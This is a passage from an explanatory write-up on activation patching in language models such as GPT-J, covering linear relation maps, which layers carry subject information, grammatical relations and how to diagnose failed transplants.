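For relations that do have a good linear map, applying the map to the state at "France" can help diagnose a failure by showing whether "French" is available there. If the map produces "French" but the patched model still answers "German", the fact was available and the transplant failed to retrieve it. Hernandez and colleagues tested a similar use on prompts meant to make GPT-J repeat a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. When the prompt repeated the false statement, the model's top answer was right 2% of the time, but the map recovered the right answer from the subject's state 54% of the time. When the prompt told the model to repeat the statement, the figures were 3% and 63%.

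The maps also suggest another reason late transplants fail. For the sports that athletes play, the map worked on subject states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, but quickly stopped working after that. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers erase such information from the subject's position to make room for predicting the next word. A late transplant might therefore fail even if the donor state had no trace of Japan, because the information needed about France would no longer be at the "France" position.

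A researcher can check this by inserting a relation state averaged over many countries into a late layer. Averaging leaves no single answer to copy. If the model doesn't answer "French", the researcher can repeat the run with the state at "France" held at its middle-layer value. If "French" then appears, the receiver's subject state was the problem. If it doesn't, the heads that extract the answer may all be in layers below the patch.

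### Grammatical relations

The explanations so far assume that the relation reaches the last token earlier than the subject does. In the noise experiments by Wang and colleagues, the order was reversed for grammatical relations. If transplants followed this order, they would copy the donor's answer or move only its subject, and there might be no transfer window.

Agarwal's pooled results are evidence against this. The subject curve is an equally weighted average over eight families of prompts, four of which are grammatical (past tenses, present participles, plurals and comparatives). The curve stays near zero for many layers while relation transfer is already rising. If the four grammatical families had high values in those layers, the average would be well above zero, so grammatical subjects cannot have taken control of the output early in these models.

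Both findings could be right. Even if a faint copy of a verb helps repair a noisy prompt, it may be too weak to outweigh the receiving prompt's intact verb in a transplant.

Tokenization may also exaggerate the early subject effect. If the tokenizer splits "walked" into "walk" and "ed", the first token of the answer is the subject. Irregular verbs such as "sing" don't have this problem.

A combined experiment could reconcile the results. It would patch from "The past tense of sing is" into "The present participle of walk is", with and without noise added to "walk". If early patches produce "sang" only with the noise, the last token carries the verb from early on, but too weakly to override an intact one. Splitting Agarwal's curves by family would also make them easier to compare with the noise results.

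### The output fits none of the four facts

When a transplant produces an output such as "the", the patched state may be unlike anything the upper layers normally process, but the transplant may still have carried the relation. Nief and colleagues often saw high probabilities for "the", punctuation or names from the prompt when they mixed the weights of two models. They suspect that the mixture makes the model uncertain, so it defaults to common words. The right name sometimes ranked just below the top token, so they counted the top five. Likewise, a transplant that ranks "French" second, behind "the", is a very different result from one that ranks it 2,000th.

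They also point out that the damage a patch can do depends on its layer. An early patch may remove information that determines what the last token reads from other positions, while a late patch may remove what the token has already read.

Testing a donor prompt that has the same relation as the receiver helps find the cause of a failed transplant. At a middle layer, patching "The capital of Japan is" into "The capital of France is" should leave the answer as "Paris", because the two states should carry the same relation and little else. If this patch also produces "the", the problem is probably in the procedure, such as a wrong position or a vector inserted at the wrong scale. If only the language donor produces "the", the next check is whether the two prompts end the same way, since the donor state also carries an answer format.
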